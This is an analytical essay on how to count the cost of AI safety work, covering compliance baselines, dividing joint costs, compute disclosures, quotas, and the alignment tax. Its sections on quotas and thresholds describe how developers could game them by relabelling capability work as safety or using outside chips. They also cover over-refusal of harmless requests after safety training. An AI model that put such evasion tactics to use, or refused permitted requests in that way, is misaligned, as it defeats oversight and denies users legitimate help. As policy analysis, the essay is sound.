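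The Future Society defends using the purchase price of chips on the grounds that capital is the bottleneck, since cloud companies often lacked large enough clusters to rent out and developers had to buy their own. It adds that its calculation leaves out the lasting value of compliance work, just as it leaves out the resale value of the chips. The point about capital is a good one for judging whether a rule would keep new companies out of the market, and Cottier and colleagues likewise recommend acquisition costs for studying barriers to entry. But amortised cost is a better measure of how much the rule adds to the cost of making a model. A developer that trains three models in turn on one cluster buys the cluster once, but The Future Society's method would count the full purchase price for each model.

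On that basis the GPT-4 figure should be about 0.8%, which is nearly four times the published one but still small. The omitted retraining matters more, because if fixing a failed model cost just 1% of €127 million, that would exceed the whole €1.03 million.

### When voluntary practice becomes law

California's SB 53, which took effect on 1 January 2026, requires large frontier developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to report on those risks before they release a powerful new model. They must also tell the state about critical safety incidents within 15 days. When Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill, it wrote that the requirements would "formalize practices" that it and many other frontier developers already followed. Its own policy on extreme risks had been public since 2023, and it said that Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Microsoft had adopted similar approaches.

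If an analyst takes those practices as the baseline, SB 53 costs such companies very little. They have to set up the incident reports and send the state confidential summaries of risks from models they use internally, and they face fines if they break their own commitments. Anthropic is not a neutral source, since a company that already does the work gains when a law makes its rivals do it too. But its description fits the pattern CSIS found across the states, where bills that mirrored industry practice became law and the most demanding ones failed. California's governor vetoed SB 1047, a more demanding predecessor that could have required developers to shut down a model completely. Legislators also dropped mandatory outside evaluation from SB 53 before passing it. Frontier AI laws may therefore look cheap because more expensive bills fail or are cut back before they pass.

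The design of SB 53 makes its cost even harder to estimate. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) explains that the law relies on companies to design their own risk management and to disclose the evidence behind it. A company can therefore reduce its compliance cost by promising less.

Anthropic also gave another reason for SB 53, which doesn't fit easily with a cost near zero. Without the law, it said, developers might face growing pressure to cut back on safety to compete. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic wrote that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning their commitments. If so, today's practice is the wrong baseline, because safety practice would have declined without the law. The law then costs companies whatever they would have saved by cutting back, and its benefit is preventing the harm that those cuts would have allowed. Supporters therefore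 can't call SB 53 nearly free if they also credit it with preventing substantial cuts to safety spending.

The White House accord of September 2026 raises the same problem before any law exists. *Six AI Companies Sign White House Accord* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) lists the signatories as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia. The commitments are voluntary, and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up part of the terms as "police yourselves". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that they include internal controls, independent audits and board oversight, and that Washington is considering giving the agreement legal force. If Congress requires independent audits in 2027, the companies will be able to point out that they already have them, though they may have them partly because they expected Congress to act.

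### Two ways to treat a voluntary commitment

An analyst can use what companies already do when the law takes effect as the baseline and count only what the law adds. The advantage is that the analyst can observe what companies do and doesn't have to guess why. EPA's approach is close to this. Its baseline includes final rules, including state rules, and normally leaves out proposed ones because they may change or never be finalized. It also includes voluntary measures that EPA expects firms to continue without a new regulation.

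The alternative is to remove the threat of regulation from the baseline as well. RPC's *Counterfactuals* (2020), guidance from the committee that checks the British government's impact assessments, does not count purely voluntary action as a cost of regulation, but treats action that firms take only because of a threat as equivalent to a regulatory cost. For example, the government created a power to make renewable energy developers offer local people a stake in their projects, as a backstop for a voluntary scheme. The department counted the extra costs of joining the scheme as costs of the measure, and the committee agreed.

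The choice of baseline can change a cost estimate from zero to millions of pounds. A British agency first estimated that new rules on ships' ballast water would have no net cost to business, because shipping companies would follow an international convention anyway in order to keep trading. The RPC objected that the companies wouldn't be doing so voluntarily. Against a baseline without the convention, the net cost came to £7.4 million a year.

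Suppose an AI developer signs a voluntary commitment and starts spending $10 million a year on outside audits. A law then requires the audits, plus a report that costs $200,000 a year. If the baseline is existing practice, the law costs $200,000 a year. If the analyst judges that customers alone would have persuaded the developer to spend $4 million on audits, and that it spent the other $6 million because it expected a law, the law costs $6.2 million a year. The analyst has to use the same baseline for benefits, so leaving the $6 million out of the costs also means leaving out the harm prevented by the audits it paid for.

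Estimating what firms would have done without the threat of regulation requires a judgement about their motives, which is often close to guesswork. The RPC gives the example of British employers who stopped keeping part of their workers' tips. Public pressure, business reasons and the prospect of a law all seem to have played a part, and the RPC thinks that separating them may often be impractical. Anthropic's 2023 policy is no easier to classify. According to CSIS, safety was then a priority for many governments, and OpenAI was calling for licences for powerful models. Any developer could reasonably have expected regulation, but that doesn't show that Anthropic would have done less if it hadn't expected any.

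A worse flaw of counting from existing practice is that some costs never appear in any assessment. EPA wants the incremental costs of a series of rules to add up to the cost of the same requirements in a single rule. In March 2005 it issued two rules for power plants five days apart, and the equipment needed for the first also reduced emissions of mercury, which the second regulated. EPA put those reductions in the baseline of the mercury rule, which was reasonable because it had already assessed the first rule. But nobody has to assess a voluntary accord. If companies adopt audits under an accord and a law later makes them compulsory, the law's assessment will leave out the $6 million in the example as existing spending, and no earlier assessment will have counted it.

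Existing practice is the better starting point for deciding whether to pass a law now, provided that the analyst also considers whether that practice would last. The British approach is better for judging what a government's whole effort on AI safety, including its threats, has cost. An assessment can report both figures, and EPA recommends sensitivity analysis where assumptions about voluntary action are a major source of uncertainty.

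### The developer's fine-tuning

The invented developer spends $60 million on alignment fine-tuning. It would have spent $40 million of this anyway, to get a model that follows instructions, stays polite and makes fewer of the mistakes that customers notice. The remaining $20 million pays for training that customers wouldn't have rewarded, such as teaching the model to refuse help with weapons:

$60 million − $40 million = $20 million

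This adds $20 million to the developer's account, or 2% of the $1 billion it spends on developing the model. That would be 4% of its spending on training compute alone.

The overhead estimate is very sensitive to the baseline. If the developer would have spent $50 million anyway, the overhead falls by half, to $10 million. If it would have spent only $30 million, the overhead rises to $30 million. A 25% error in the baseline produces a 50% error in the overhead, even when the developer knows its total spending exactly.

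## Costs that serve safety and capability at once

The fine-tuning estimate treated the $60 million as paying for two separate kinds of training, $40 million for customers and $20 million for safety. Many expenses are harder to divide. The same software can test whether a model writes good code and whether it will help someone write malware, and engineers need to build most of it only once. Economists call an expense that serves two purposes a joint cost.

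Dividing a joint cost is a separate problem from choosing a baseline, and it remains even when everyone agrees on the facts. A developer can know exactly what its test software cost, and that its safety and capability teams both need it, yet have no obvious way to decide how much of the cost to assign to safety. US surveys of pollution-control spending had the same difficulty with machines that were both cleaner and more productive.

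### Dividing a $10 million platform

Suppose a testing platform would cost $8 million to build for capability tests alone, $6 million for safety tests alone and $10 million for both. Two separate platforms would cost $14 million, so sharing one would save $4 million.

The *stand-alone cost* of a purpose is the cost of serving that purpose alone, which for safety is $6 million. The *incremental cost* of safety is the cost of adding it to a platform that already serves capability, which is $10 million − $8 million = $2 million.

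The *Shapley value*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley published in 1953, is the average of what a purpose adds over all the orders of adding it. There are only two orders here. If safety comes first it adds $6 million, and if it comes second it adds $2 million:

½ × $6 million + ½ × $2 million = $4 million

| Rule | Safety | Capability | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone cost | $6 million | $8 million | $14 million |
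| Incremental cost | $2 million | $4 million | $6 million |
| Shapley value | $4 million | $6 million | $10 million |

Only the Shapley values add up to the platform's actual cost. By these figures, $4 million of that cost is common to both purposes, for instance the servers and the database of results, while another $2 million is for safety alone and $4 million is for capability alone. Adding the two stand-alone costs counts the common $4 million twice, and adding the two incremental costs leaves it out. The Shapley values count it once by splitting it equally between safety and capability.

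The result of an equal split depends on how many purposes are on the list. Suppose the safety team describes its work as two purposes, testing for misuse and testing for loss of control, and each needs the common part plus $1 million of its own. The common $4 million is now split three ways, and the total assigned to safety rises from $4 million to $4.67 million, even though the platform hasn't changed.

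For a law that requires safety tests, the right figure is normally the incremental cost, which is $2 million if the developer would have built the capability platform anyway. The stand-alone cost suits an organisation that can't share a platform, such as a government institute that has to build its own. It also limits what the developer can reasonably charge its safety team, which could build its own platform for $6 million. The Shapley value is most useful for dividing a budget or comparing companies, because it counts every dollar exactly once.

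### Anthropic's 6%

Developers say little in public about how they divide their resources between safety and capability. One exception is Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026. Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research and development compute for safety between 13 and 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

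The 6% is a share of research compute, so it excludes salaries and the compute used to answer customers' questions. If research used half of a company's compute, the 6% would be 3% of the company's total compute.

A single week can also be unrepresentative. Suppose a developer uses 6 units of compute for safety research and 94 for other research. If a large training run then doubles the 94 to 188, safety's share falls from 6% to 3.1%, although the safety researchers have as much compute as before. Anthropic said it would expect its numbers to shift if companies coordinated on slowing AI development.

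The company also plans to give evaluators from several outside organisations access comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams, so that they can monitor figures like this one. In *Anthropic, 내부의 AI 개발 속도를 측정하는 3가지 지표 공개 공개*, a Korean summary of the disclosure, Park (2026) writes that an outside check of the compute figures would require the company to publish its category definitions with the numbers. Someone would also have to rerun the classifier, the software that sorts the work into categories, on a random sample.

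Anthropic says it tracks compute because it is "among the most verifiable inputs" to AI research (quoted in Wheatley, 2026, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*). An auditor can verify the quantity of compute by checking how many chips ran and for how long. But safety's share of that compute depends on the purpose of each job, which is much harder to verify.

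Sorting jobs into categories also handles joint costs crudely. If the $10 million platform were a single job, a classifier would have to assign the full $10 million to either safety or capability. None of the three allocation rules produces either split. A company could get closer to the incremental cost by recording the safety tests as separate jobs, but its figure would then depend partly on how its engineers happen to organise their work.

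### Where to draw the line around capability research

Dean and Larsen (2026), who want to slow AI development, give the most detailed public scheme for classifying compute in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. They propose that AI companies record every job that runs on their chips. For a research job, the record would include its owner, the type and number of chip-hours, the code and datasets, and links to any jobs or AI agents it started. For a monitoring job, it would include a link to the work being monitored. The company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, then use both AI and human judgement to decide which jobs count as capability work.

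Dean and Larsen deliberately define capability work broadly, to include any compute that has a positive effect on capability, even if the same work also improves safety. Research that makes a model better at ignoring malicious instructions hidden in a web page would probably count, because it also makes the model a more reliable assistant. They admit that capability work is hard to define crisply and that there are many edge cases, but they think the exact line matters little as long as companies can't use the exempt compute for work with large effects on capability.

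Their example of a disclosure looks like this:

| Use of compute | Share |
|---|---|
| Capability research and development | 64% |
| Serving customers | 19% |
| Customer traffic that feeds back into training | 2% |
| Research with minimal effect on capability | 4% |
| Filters that check for misuse | 4% |
| Idle chips | 7% |

Even with every job classified, safety's share can be stated in several ways. Research with minimal effect on capability uses 4% of all compute and about 6% of research compute (4 out of 68), which is close to Anthropic's figure. Including the misuse filters, the safety share of all compute would be 8%. Some of the 4% may not be safety research, since a project can have little effect on capability without making anything safer.

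Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, draw a similar line and explain why it should be so strict. They want a definition that still works when companies reframe their activities to escape it, so they would rather count harmless work as capability research than miss capability research that a company describes as something else. They say the simplest robust definition would count everything an AI company does. Theirs exempts some narrowly defined safety work and product development, partly so that companies can use their remaining compute to improve safety.

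This definition is sensible for a limit on capability research, where the danger is that companies will hide some of it. But it counts any project that serves both purposes entirely as capability work, so only work that nobody would do for capability's sake counts as safety. Using it to estimate safety spending would therefore give too low a figure whenever joint work is common.

#### How large the errors could be

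Dean and Larsen don't think their basic method is robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would put companies under strong pressure to cheat. They argue that extra auditing measures could limit the error to about 6% even under significant adversarial pressure. Two of the tricks that worry them most are running capability work on someone else's chips and labelling it as something else. Both can happen without anyone intending to deceive. For instance, a team with a tight limit on capability research may classify a borderline project as something else.

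An error of that size would be tolerable for a limit on capability research. If the 6% means six percentage points of total compute, a company that reported 66% might be using 72%. For the safety share, the error would be too large to tolerate, because six points is more than the whole 4% in the example. The 6% is also a projection for a scheme that is still a proposal. Larsen and Dean (2026) introduced the scheme on the blog of the AI Futures Project, a research group that forecasts AI development. They wrote that they were "not very confident in any given detail" and had published quickly because the matter was urgent.

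### Exempting safety work from thresholds

How safety work is counted also matters for laws that apply only to models trained with more than a set amount of computation. If a law sets the threshold at 10^26 operations and counts safety training towards it, a developer just below the threshold has a reason to do less safety training. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) therefore suggests letting developers leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, provided that it doesn't also make the model more capable. Its examples include removing child sexual abuse material from training data, fine-tuning a model to refuse criminal requests, and testing it for national security risks.

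The exemption could decide whether a law applies. A developer that used 1.05 × 10^26 operations would be above the threshold, but if it could show that 6% of them were purely for safety, its count would fall below it, to 0.99 × 10^26. The developer therefore has a reason to classify as much of its computation as possible as safety work. Casper and colleagues call such relabelling "safetywashing", a term they take from earlier research, and want each exemption to come with a rigorous justification that an auditor can check.

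Most of their other principles are about stopping developers from leaving things out:

- Developers should count all the technical costs and compute that go into a model, including failed versions and any other models they trained to help make it.
- They can leave out open models and datasets that they got free from others. Regulators may still want to count anything the same developer released shortly beforehand, since otherwise it could publish a half-finished model and then treat it as free.
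- Reasonable estimates are acceptable where exact figures aren't available, but developers should explain them in an itemised report.
- Cost and compute should have separate thresholds, and regulators should update both regularly.

The first principle addresses cases like DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model that its developer reported as costing less than $6 million. Casper and colleagues object that this figure left out the cost of DeepSeek-R1, another model used to train V3. Omitting costs this way can also inflate a safety percentage, as shown by the GPT-4 figures that counted only the final training run.

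These principles are a good basis for counting pure safety work, but they aren't enough to measure the full safety overhead. They cover only development, and Casper and colleagues exclude human labour from their definition of development. Work that both reduces risk and improves capability also counts towards the threshold in full, and the principles offer no way to divide it between the two purposes.

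### Quotas for safety

Some proposals set a fixed share for developers to spend on safety work, without estimating what that work costs. Such a quota is easy to explain, requires no estimate of the harm avoided, and could protect safety teams when competition intensifies.

OpenAI made the best-known promise of this kind in July 2023. It announced the Superalignment team, which would work on controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and pledged 20% of the compute it had secured by then. Jan Leike, who co-led the team, said when he resigned in May 2024 that it had sometimes struggled to get compute. OpenAI disbanded the team that month. The company later wrote that the pledge had always covered safety efforts across the whole company, and that it was still keeping it. Critics thought this contradicted the original announcement. Outsiders could not check whether OpenAI was keeping the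 pledge, because they had no definition of "safety efforts" and no count of the compute.

The pledge was also smaller than it sounded, because it was a share of the compute that OpenAI had secured by July 2023, to be used over several years. If the company's total compute later grew tenfold, the whole pledge would be 2% of the new total.

In 2023, Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and other AI researchers called on big technology companies and public funders to devote at least a third of their AI research budgets to safety and ethical use. A budget includes salaries, so a company could meet this target while giving safety far less than a third of its research compute. "Ethical use" could also cover a lot of work that has little to do with dangerous models.

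The 2026 proposals mostly concern compute. One option in AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* would reserve at least 70% of a company's compute for serving customers and at least 25% for what the group calls transparent safety work. That leaves at most 5% for everything else, including capability research. A company that relabelled some capability research as safety work, using another 1% of its compute, could raise its capability research from 5% to 6% of compute, an increase of a fifth.

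ptd (2026), in *We need commitments for 25% compute for safety by 205 ECI points*, a post by a pseudonymous writer on the forum LessWrong, asks for 25% once models reach a certain score on an index of AI capability. The target score is 205, and ptd puts OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at 169. The percentage comes from nuclear power, where ptd found that safety often makes up 20–30% of a plant's capital costs, and took the midpoint. It's a weak basis for a number. Nuclear plants have joint costs too, since a cooling system both keeps the reactor running and prevents a meltdown, and the right share for concrete and steel tells us little about the right share for compute. But ptd doesn't claim that 25% is enough, and argues mainly that companies might actually accept a moderate commitment and that it would set a useful precedent.

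#### The relabelling problem

All of these quotas give developers a reason to call work "safety". Suppose a developer uses 6% of its research compute for pure safety work, 20% for work that improves both safety and capability, and 74% for pure capability work. The developer's safety share is 6% if the joint work counts as capability and 26% if it counts as safety. Counting it as safety would therefore let the developer meet a 25% quota without reallocating any compute.

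A company could label joint work as safety without lying, because the work does improve safety, though it could also defend labeling it as capability. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead* that OpenAI has said its new safety monitoring adds about 20% to compute. Depending on how much of a company's compute such monitoring applies to, it could fill much of a broadly worded quota before the company had done any safety research.

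A quota also measures spending, which can be misleading even if all the labels are right. A developer that finds a way to run the same safety tests with half the compute has done something useful, but its safety share falls, and it may have to find other uses for the chips to stay above the minimum.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) finds in an economic model that committing a constant share of compute to safety research before anyone knows how well that research works costs little. The exception is research that also advances capability, as joint work does.

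#### What an audit can settle

Supporters of compute reporting reply that a clear definition and an independent audit would make relabelling much harder. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that companies should regularly report their compute use and that third-party auditors should verify the reports, ideally with government support. Dean and Larsen suggest a report every two weeks, describing perhaps 30 non-capability projects chosen at random, weighted by compute use. They would also like the reports to carry legal liability, for instance as part of a company's financial disclosures.

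Random sampling can be quite powerful. If a fraction p of the compute in that category really went to capability research, the chance that at least one of the 30 projects is mislabelled is:

1 − (1 − p)^30

A company that mislabels 10% of its projects has about a 96% chance of being caught in each report. At 2%, the chance is 45%, but a company that cheated for months would face that risk every two weeks. The weak point is that readers must recognise a mislabelled project from its description. If they could spot only one in five, the chance of catching the company that mislabels 10% would fall from 96% to 45% per report.

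Audits can probably limit plain mislabelling, especially when it is large and lasts for months. But a joint project has no true safety share, so an auditor can only check that the company applied the agreed rule. That rule can affect which research gets done. If joint work counts as capability, a developer with a safety quota has a reason to prefer safety research that is useless for its products, even when research that serves both purposes would reduce risk more. If joint work counts as safety, the developer may be able to meet the quota with work it would have done anyway.

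A company could avoid much of this by reporting joint work separately. In the example above, it would publish 6% safety, 20% joint and 74% capability. Readers could see that the safety share lies between 6% and 26%. The company would gain nothing by moving work between labels unless a quota or threshold depended on it.

### The developer's testing platform

The invented developer builds the $10 million platform for both of its testing teams and enters the Shapley value, $4 million, in its account. The $4 million is 0.4% of the $1 billion it spends on developing the model, and covers only building the platform. The staff and compute for running safety tests are a separate cost.

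Under a strict definition of safety overhead, the entry should be $2 million if the company was certain to build the $8 million capability platform anyway. The company could estimate what it would have spent on fine-tuning for commercial reasons, but it planned the platform for both teams from the start. It can't say whether it would have paid $8 million for capability tests alone or chosen something cheaper. The $4 million figure therefore rests on a convention for dividing the cost. The incremental rule would put the entry at $2 million and the stand-alone rule at $6 million, and a company trying to fill a safety quota would be tempted to enter all $10 million.

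## Capability lost through alignment fine-tuning

The invented developer spends an extra $20 million on data, staff and compute for fine-tuning. The same training may also make the model worse at mathematics, coding or answering customers' questions, and the $20 million doesn't include that loss. Researchers call the loss the alignment tax, or sometimes the safety tax. A developer can spend very little on safety training and still lose a lot of capability, so the spending and the lost capability need separate estimates.

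### What the training costs

Some of the earliest detailed figures are for InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI fine-tuned with human feedback. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) reports the compute in petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at 10^15 operations a second. Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days. Fine-tuning the largest model on human-written examples took 4.9, and reinforcement learning took 60, or 1.6% of the pretraining compute. OpenAI also hired about 40 contractors to write and rank answers.

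Hardly any of this was safety overhead, because InstructGPT mainly learned to follow instructions, and in most cases it followed harmful ones too.

*Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures for open models with 6.9 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model). The models were trained on 550 billion tokens (words or pieces of words) before fine-tuning and about 4 billion in the first stage of fine-tuning, or 0.7% as many. Each token takes roughly the same compute in both, so the first stage also used about 0.7% as much compute. Safety examples made up 150,000 of the 2.15 million fine-tuning conversations, or 7%. If they were of average length, they used about 0.05% of the training compute. A second stage, which uses pairs of better and worse answers, would add something to both shares of compute.

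For the hypothetical developer, 0.05% of $500 million is $250,000, so most of its $20 million would have to go to something else, such as paying experts to write and check examples. Reinforcement learning can need far more compute on a large reasoning model, which writes out its thinking before it answers. In *SAVeR²*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) used 1,024 chips for 500 training steps to align the 671-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1.

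At the other extreme, Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, trained a 32-billion-parameter reasoning model to refuse harmful requests. The training took ten minutes on eight chips, which costs about $4 at an assumed $3 per chip-hour. It nearly halved the model's average score on three reasoning tests.

### Before and after

The usual definition of the alignment tax is simple:

alignment tax = score before safety training − score after it

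If the score rises, the tax is negative. *SAVeR²* sets negative values to zero. This is reasonable for describing a loss but unsuitable for estimating costs, because an average over many tests would then include all of the losses and none of the gains.

The definition does not specify which model "before" refers to. Early studies compared the fine-tuned model with the raw pretrained one, so their figures also include the effects of training that customers wanted. The right baseline for safety overhead is the model the developer would have sold without the extra safety training.

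A more serious problem is that the formula omits how safe the model became. Huang and colleagues trained the same reasoning model separately on two sets of 1,000 examples. One set showed brief reasoning in fixed wording followed by a refusal, and the other showed long reasoning followed by a safe answer. They then asked 1,000 new harmful questions and counted the harmful answers.

| Model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
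|---|---|---|
| Before reasoning training | 40.8 | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4 | 60.4% |
| Then trained on short refusals | 32.5 | 0.8% |
| Then trained on long reasoning | 56.3 | 30.8% |

The tax is 30.9 points with the short refusals and 7.1 with the long reasoning. These figures don't compare the two methods at the same level of safety, because the long reasoning left a model that still answered almost a third of harmful questions harmfully. A developer that needs that rate to be below 5% can't use the 7.1 figure. It would have to keep training with the long reasoning until the rate fell below 5%, if it ever did, and measure the capability loss at that point.

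A model can lose capability without becoming safer. When Huang and colleagues fine-tuned another model, LIMO-32B, on the long-reasoning examples, its score on a test of graduate-level science fell by 8 points, and the share of its answers that were harmful rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%.

*Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) therefore defines the tax as the capability lost in bringing a model to a stated safety target. The definition also limits how often the model may refuse harmless requests, since otherwise a model that refused everything would meet the target.

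The larger loss that Huang and colleagues found is probably a poor guide to how much capability a careful developer would lose. The short-refusal data contained only harmful questions, all paired with the same brief thought, so the model may have learned to stop reasoning. It scored lower than it had before reasoning training. But the experiment does show that cheap training can have large side effects.

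### The choice of tests

Alignment fine-tuning made InstructGPT worse than GPT-3 on two tests of reading comprehension, one of choosing the best ending for a passage, and one of translation from French. But on the work that customers wanted, it improved the answers more than making the model a hundred times larger did. Contractors preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3 with 175 billion.

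One way to reconcile these results is to weight each test by how much people use the ability it measures. In Ouyang and colleagues' sample of customer requests, 45.6% were for the model to write something and only 2.6% were questions about a supplied text, which the reading tests measure the ability to answer. A loss on those tests still matters to a law firm that uses the model to search contracts, but an unweighted average would exaggerate its effect on customers as a whole.

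The measured loss also depends on the format of the test. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared models of several sizes before and after training them to be helpful and harmless. Small models suffered what the researchers call "severe 'alignment taxes'". The models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better after training when given only the question, and as well as before when also given a few solved examples. A likely explanation is that the training taught the models to recognise what kind of answer a question required, which they could otherwise have learned from the examples. If so, the gain came mostly from training that customers would have paid for, and is little evidence of the effect of refusals.

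These results fit those of Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), who found in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* that modest alignment measures did not compromise the performance of large models. Bai and colleagues warn that studying only small models could lead to wrong conclusions about large ones. But Huang and colleagues' models had 32 billion parameters and still lost a great deal of capability, so large models are not protected from the effects of a poor training method.

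Some benchmarks can't detect a loss of capability because the best models all score nearly the same. *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026) cites a study that found a high or very high level of this problem in 29 of 60 widely used benchmarks. It also cites a review of 445 articles on benchmarks, which found that only 16% of the articles used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results.

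Chance can change scores on small tests substantially. One of Huang and colleagues' three reasoning tests, the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, has only 30 problems. The long-reasoning model solved three fewer after fine-tuning, which accounts for almost half of its 7.1-point average loss.

Finally, some losses are intended. If a test includes questions on growing dangerous viruses, a model that has learned to refuse them will score lower. The training is meant to produce these refusals, so counting the lower score as a cost would overstate the cost of successful safety work.

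### Reducing the loss

The first well-known remedy was to keep training the model on pretraining text during reinforcement learning. Ouyang and colleagues mixed in eight pretraining examples for every answer the model generated in training. The model recovered most of what it had lost and scored higher than GPT-3 at choosing the right ending for a passage, but it still scored lower on reading comprehension and translation. They also tried increasing the penalty for diverging from the original model, but even a hundred times the normal penalty didn't fix the losses.

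#### Gradient projection

A newer method changes the training step itself. At each step, training calculates a gradient, the direction in which to adjust the model's parameters. If the gradient for safety points partly along a direction that affects general ability, the step may damage that ability. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning*, remove that part. With a single reference direction u, of length one, the safety gradient g becomes:

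g′ = g − (g · u)u

They find the reference directions from a few hundred general examples and recalculate them every few steps. The protection is approximate because it holds only for small steps and for abilities that resemble the examples.

The table gives averages for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model with 7 billion parameters, after two stages of safety training.

| Training | Four safety tests | Six capability tests | Alignment tax |
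|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.8 | 56.9 | – |
| Standard | 88.4 | 51.8 | 5.1 |
| With general data mixed in | 73.7 | 54.1 | 2.9 |
| With gradient projection | 87.8 | 55.0 | 1.9 |

Gradient projection cut the tax by more than 60% compared with standard training, and the comparison is close to fair because the two methods reached nearly the same average safety. Mixing in general data also reduced the tax but made the model much less safe. On a second model, Llama 3.1 8B, standard training and projection again had almost equal safety averages, even though the score on one safety test dropped from 59.4 to 45.8.

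The paper's summary figure, "average performance gain", is less useful. It averages the percentage changes on all ten tests, safety and capability together, and comes to 34.0% for standard training and 42.7% for projection. About 7.5 points of the 8.8-point difference come from one test of factual questions, on which projection raised the score from 0.5% to 3.0%.

Projection also lengthens training. The first stage took 2 hours 56 minutes with projection, compared with 1 hour 49 minutes without it and 4 hours 5 minutes when general data was mixed in. Projection therefore reduces the loss of capability but raises the developer's direct cost, and an assessment needs to count both to judge the method accurately.

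#### Rewards for safe reasoning

*SAVeR²* combines a similar projection with reinforcement learning. A second AI model grades each response on whether its reasoning considers safety, whether any part of it is harmful, whether the answer agrees with the reasoning, and whether the answer is useful. Practice problems in mathematics and coding, whose answers a program can check, help maintain general ability.

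The 7-billion-parameter model's safety average rose from 44.0 to 92.8, and its general average fell only from 65.5 to 64.8. The 14-billion-parameter model's general average rose by 0.5 points, less than solving one more AIME problem would add. At 671 billion parameters, the score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell from 86.6 to 85.3.

The smaller of these models lost 6 points on one coding test, and its general average leaves out refusals of harmless requests, so the paper's description of the method as "effectively eliminating the safety tax" is too generous. The original model refused 5% of harmless requests that look suspicious, and the trained model refused 48%. Extra training on harmless examples brought this down to 22%, with slightly lower safety scores. The general average of 64.8 seems to belong to the version that refused 48%, since the safety scores match.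 A customer with a legitimate question about poisons would notice the extra refusals long before the 0.7-point fall in the general average.

#### Changing the pretraining data

Tice and colleagues intervened earlier, adding synthetic documents about AI systems behaving well, equal to about 1% of the pretraining data. Given scenarios with a safe and an unsafe option, the model chose the unsafe one 9% of the time, compared with 45% for a model trained without the documents. On scenarios from sources that the documents didn't cover, the rates were 6% and 40%. Much of the difference remained after ordinary fine-tuning.

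Each training run took about 20,000 chip-hours, or $60,000 at $3 an hour, so training on 1% more data would cost about $600. Generating the documents, about 11 billion tokens of good and bad examples, would cost extra. Average performance on seven capability tests fell by at most 4 percentage points. Those 4 points could be worth far more than the cost of the training, though Tice and colleagues call the drop minimal.

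*Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) describes further remedies, including one that during safety training freezes the parameters most important for reasoning. With so many methods available, the tax is best understood as a property of a particular training recipe, so developers that report a tax should name the recipe they used.

### Losses in other languages

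A developer that tests its model only in English may underestimate the loss. In *Who Pays More for Safety?*, Yoon, Park and Ritter (2026) compared four open models with copies whose refusal mechanism had been disabled. They asked 300 harmless but suspicious-sounding questions in each of English, Chinese, Vietnamese, Arabic, Korean and Thai, and another AI model judged which of the two answers was more helpful. They measured the loss in each language as the share of comparisons that the copy without the refusal mechanism won.

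Safety training generally reduced helpfulness more in other languages than in English. In Chinese, it improved safety nearly as much as in English, but most of the models lost more helpfulness. Many languages had both weaker protection and a greater loss of helpfulness. Qwen3-32B appeared to lose little helpfulness in some languages only because its safety training had little effect there, which is another reason to hold the safety level fixed.

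Refusals explained only part of the loss. On two of the three question sets, the models refused about as often as their copies but gave less detailed and less practical answers, a difference that counting refusals would not reveal.

One weakness of the method is that disabling refusals isn't the same as never having trained the model to refuse. Another is that the non-English questions were machine translations. The method also measures the loss as a share of wins, which doesn't show how much worse the losing answers were, so the loss can't be converted into money. The method is still useful for finding out which customers bear the loss.

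### Larger models

If the effort of making a model safe grew faster than the model, safety overhead would take up an ever larger part of developers' budgets. Canale tested this by measuring how much compute it takes to bring models of different sizes to the same safety target. He fitted the results to a power law:

effort = a × N^α

Here N is the number of parameters, a is a constant and α is the exponent. If α is 1, a model ten times larger needs ten times the effort. Canale preregistered both his studies, publishing his methods and decision rules before he saw the results.

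The first study reused public data on small text classifiers with up to 2.6 billion parameters. It measured the compute needed to bring the success rate of attacks on a spam filter below 10%. The second study fine-tuned Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters to correct false answers and risky stated preferences, such as a wish for power, and required each model to stay within 2 points of its original MMLU score.

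| Problem | Exponent | 95% interval | Effort for a model ten times larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacks on a spam filter | 0.60 | 0.42 to 0.78 | 4.0 times |
| False answers | −0.05 | −0.39 to 0.22 | 0.9 times |
| Risky stated preferences | 0.48 | 0.36 to 0.60 | 3.0 times |

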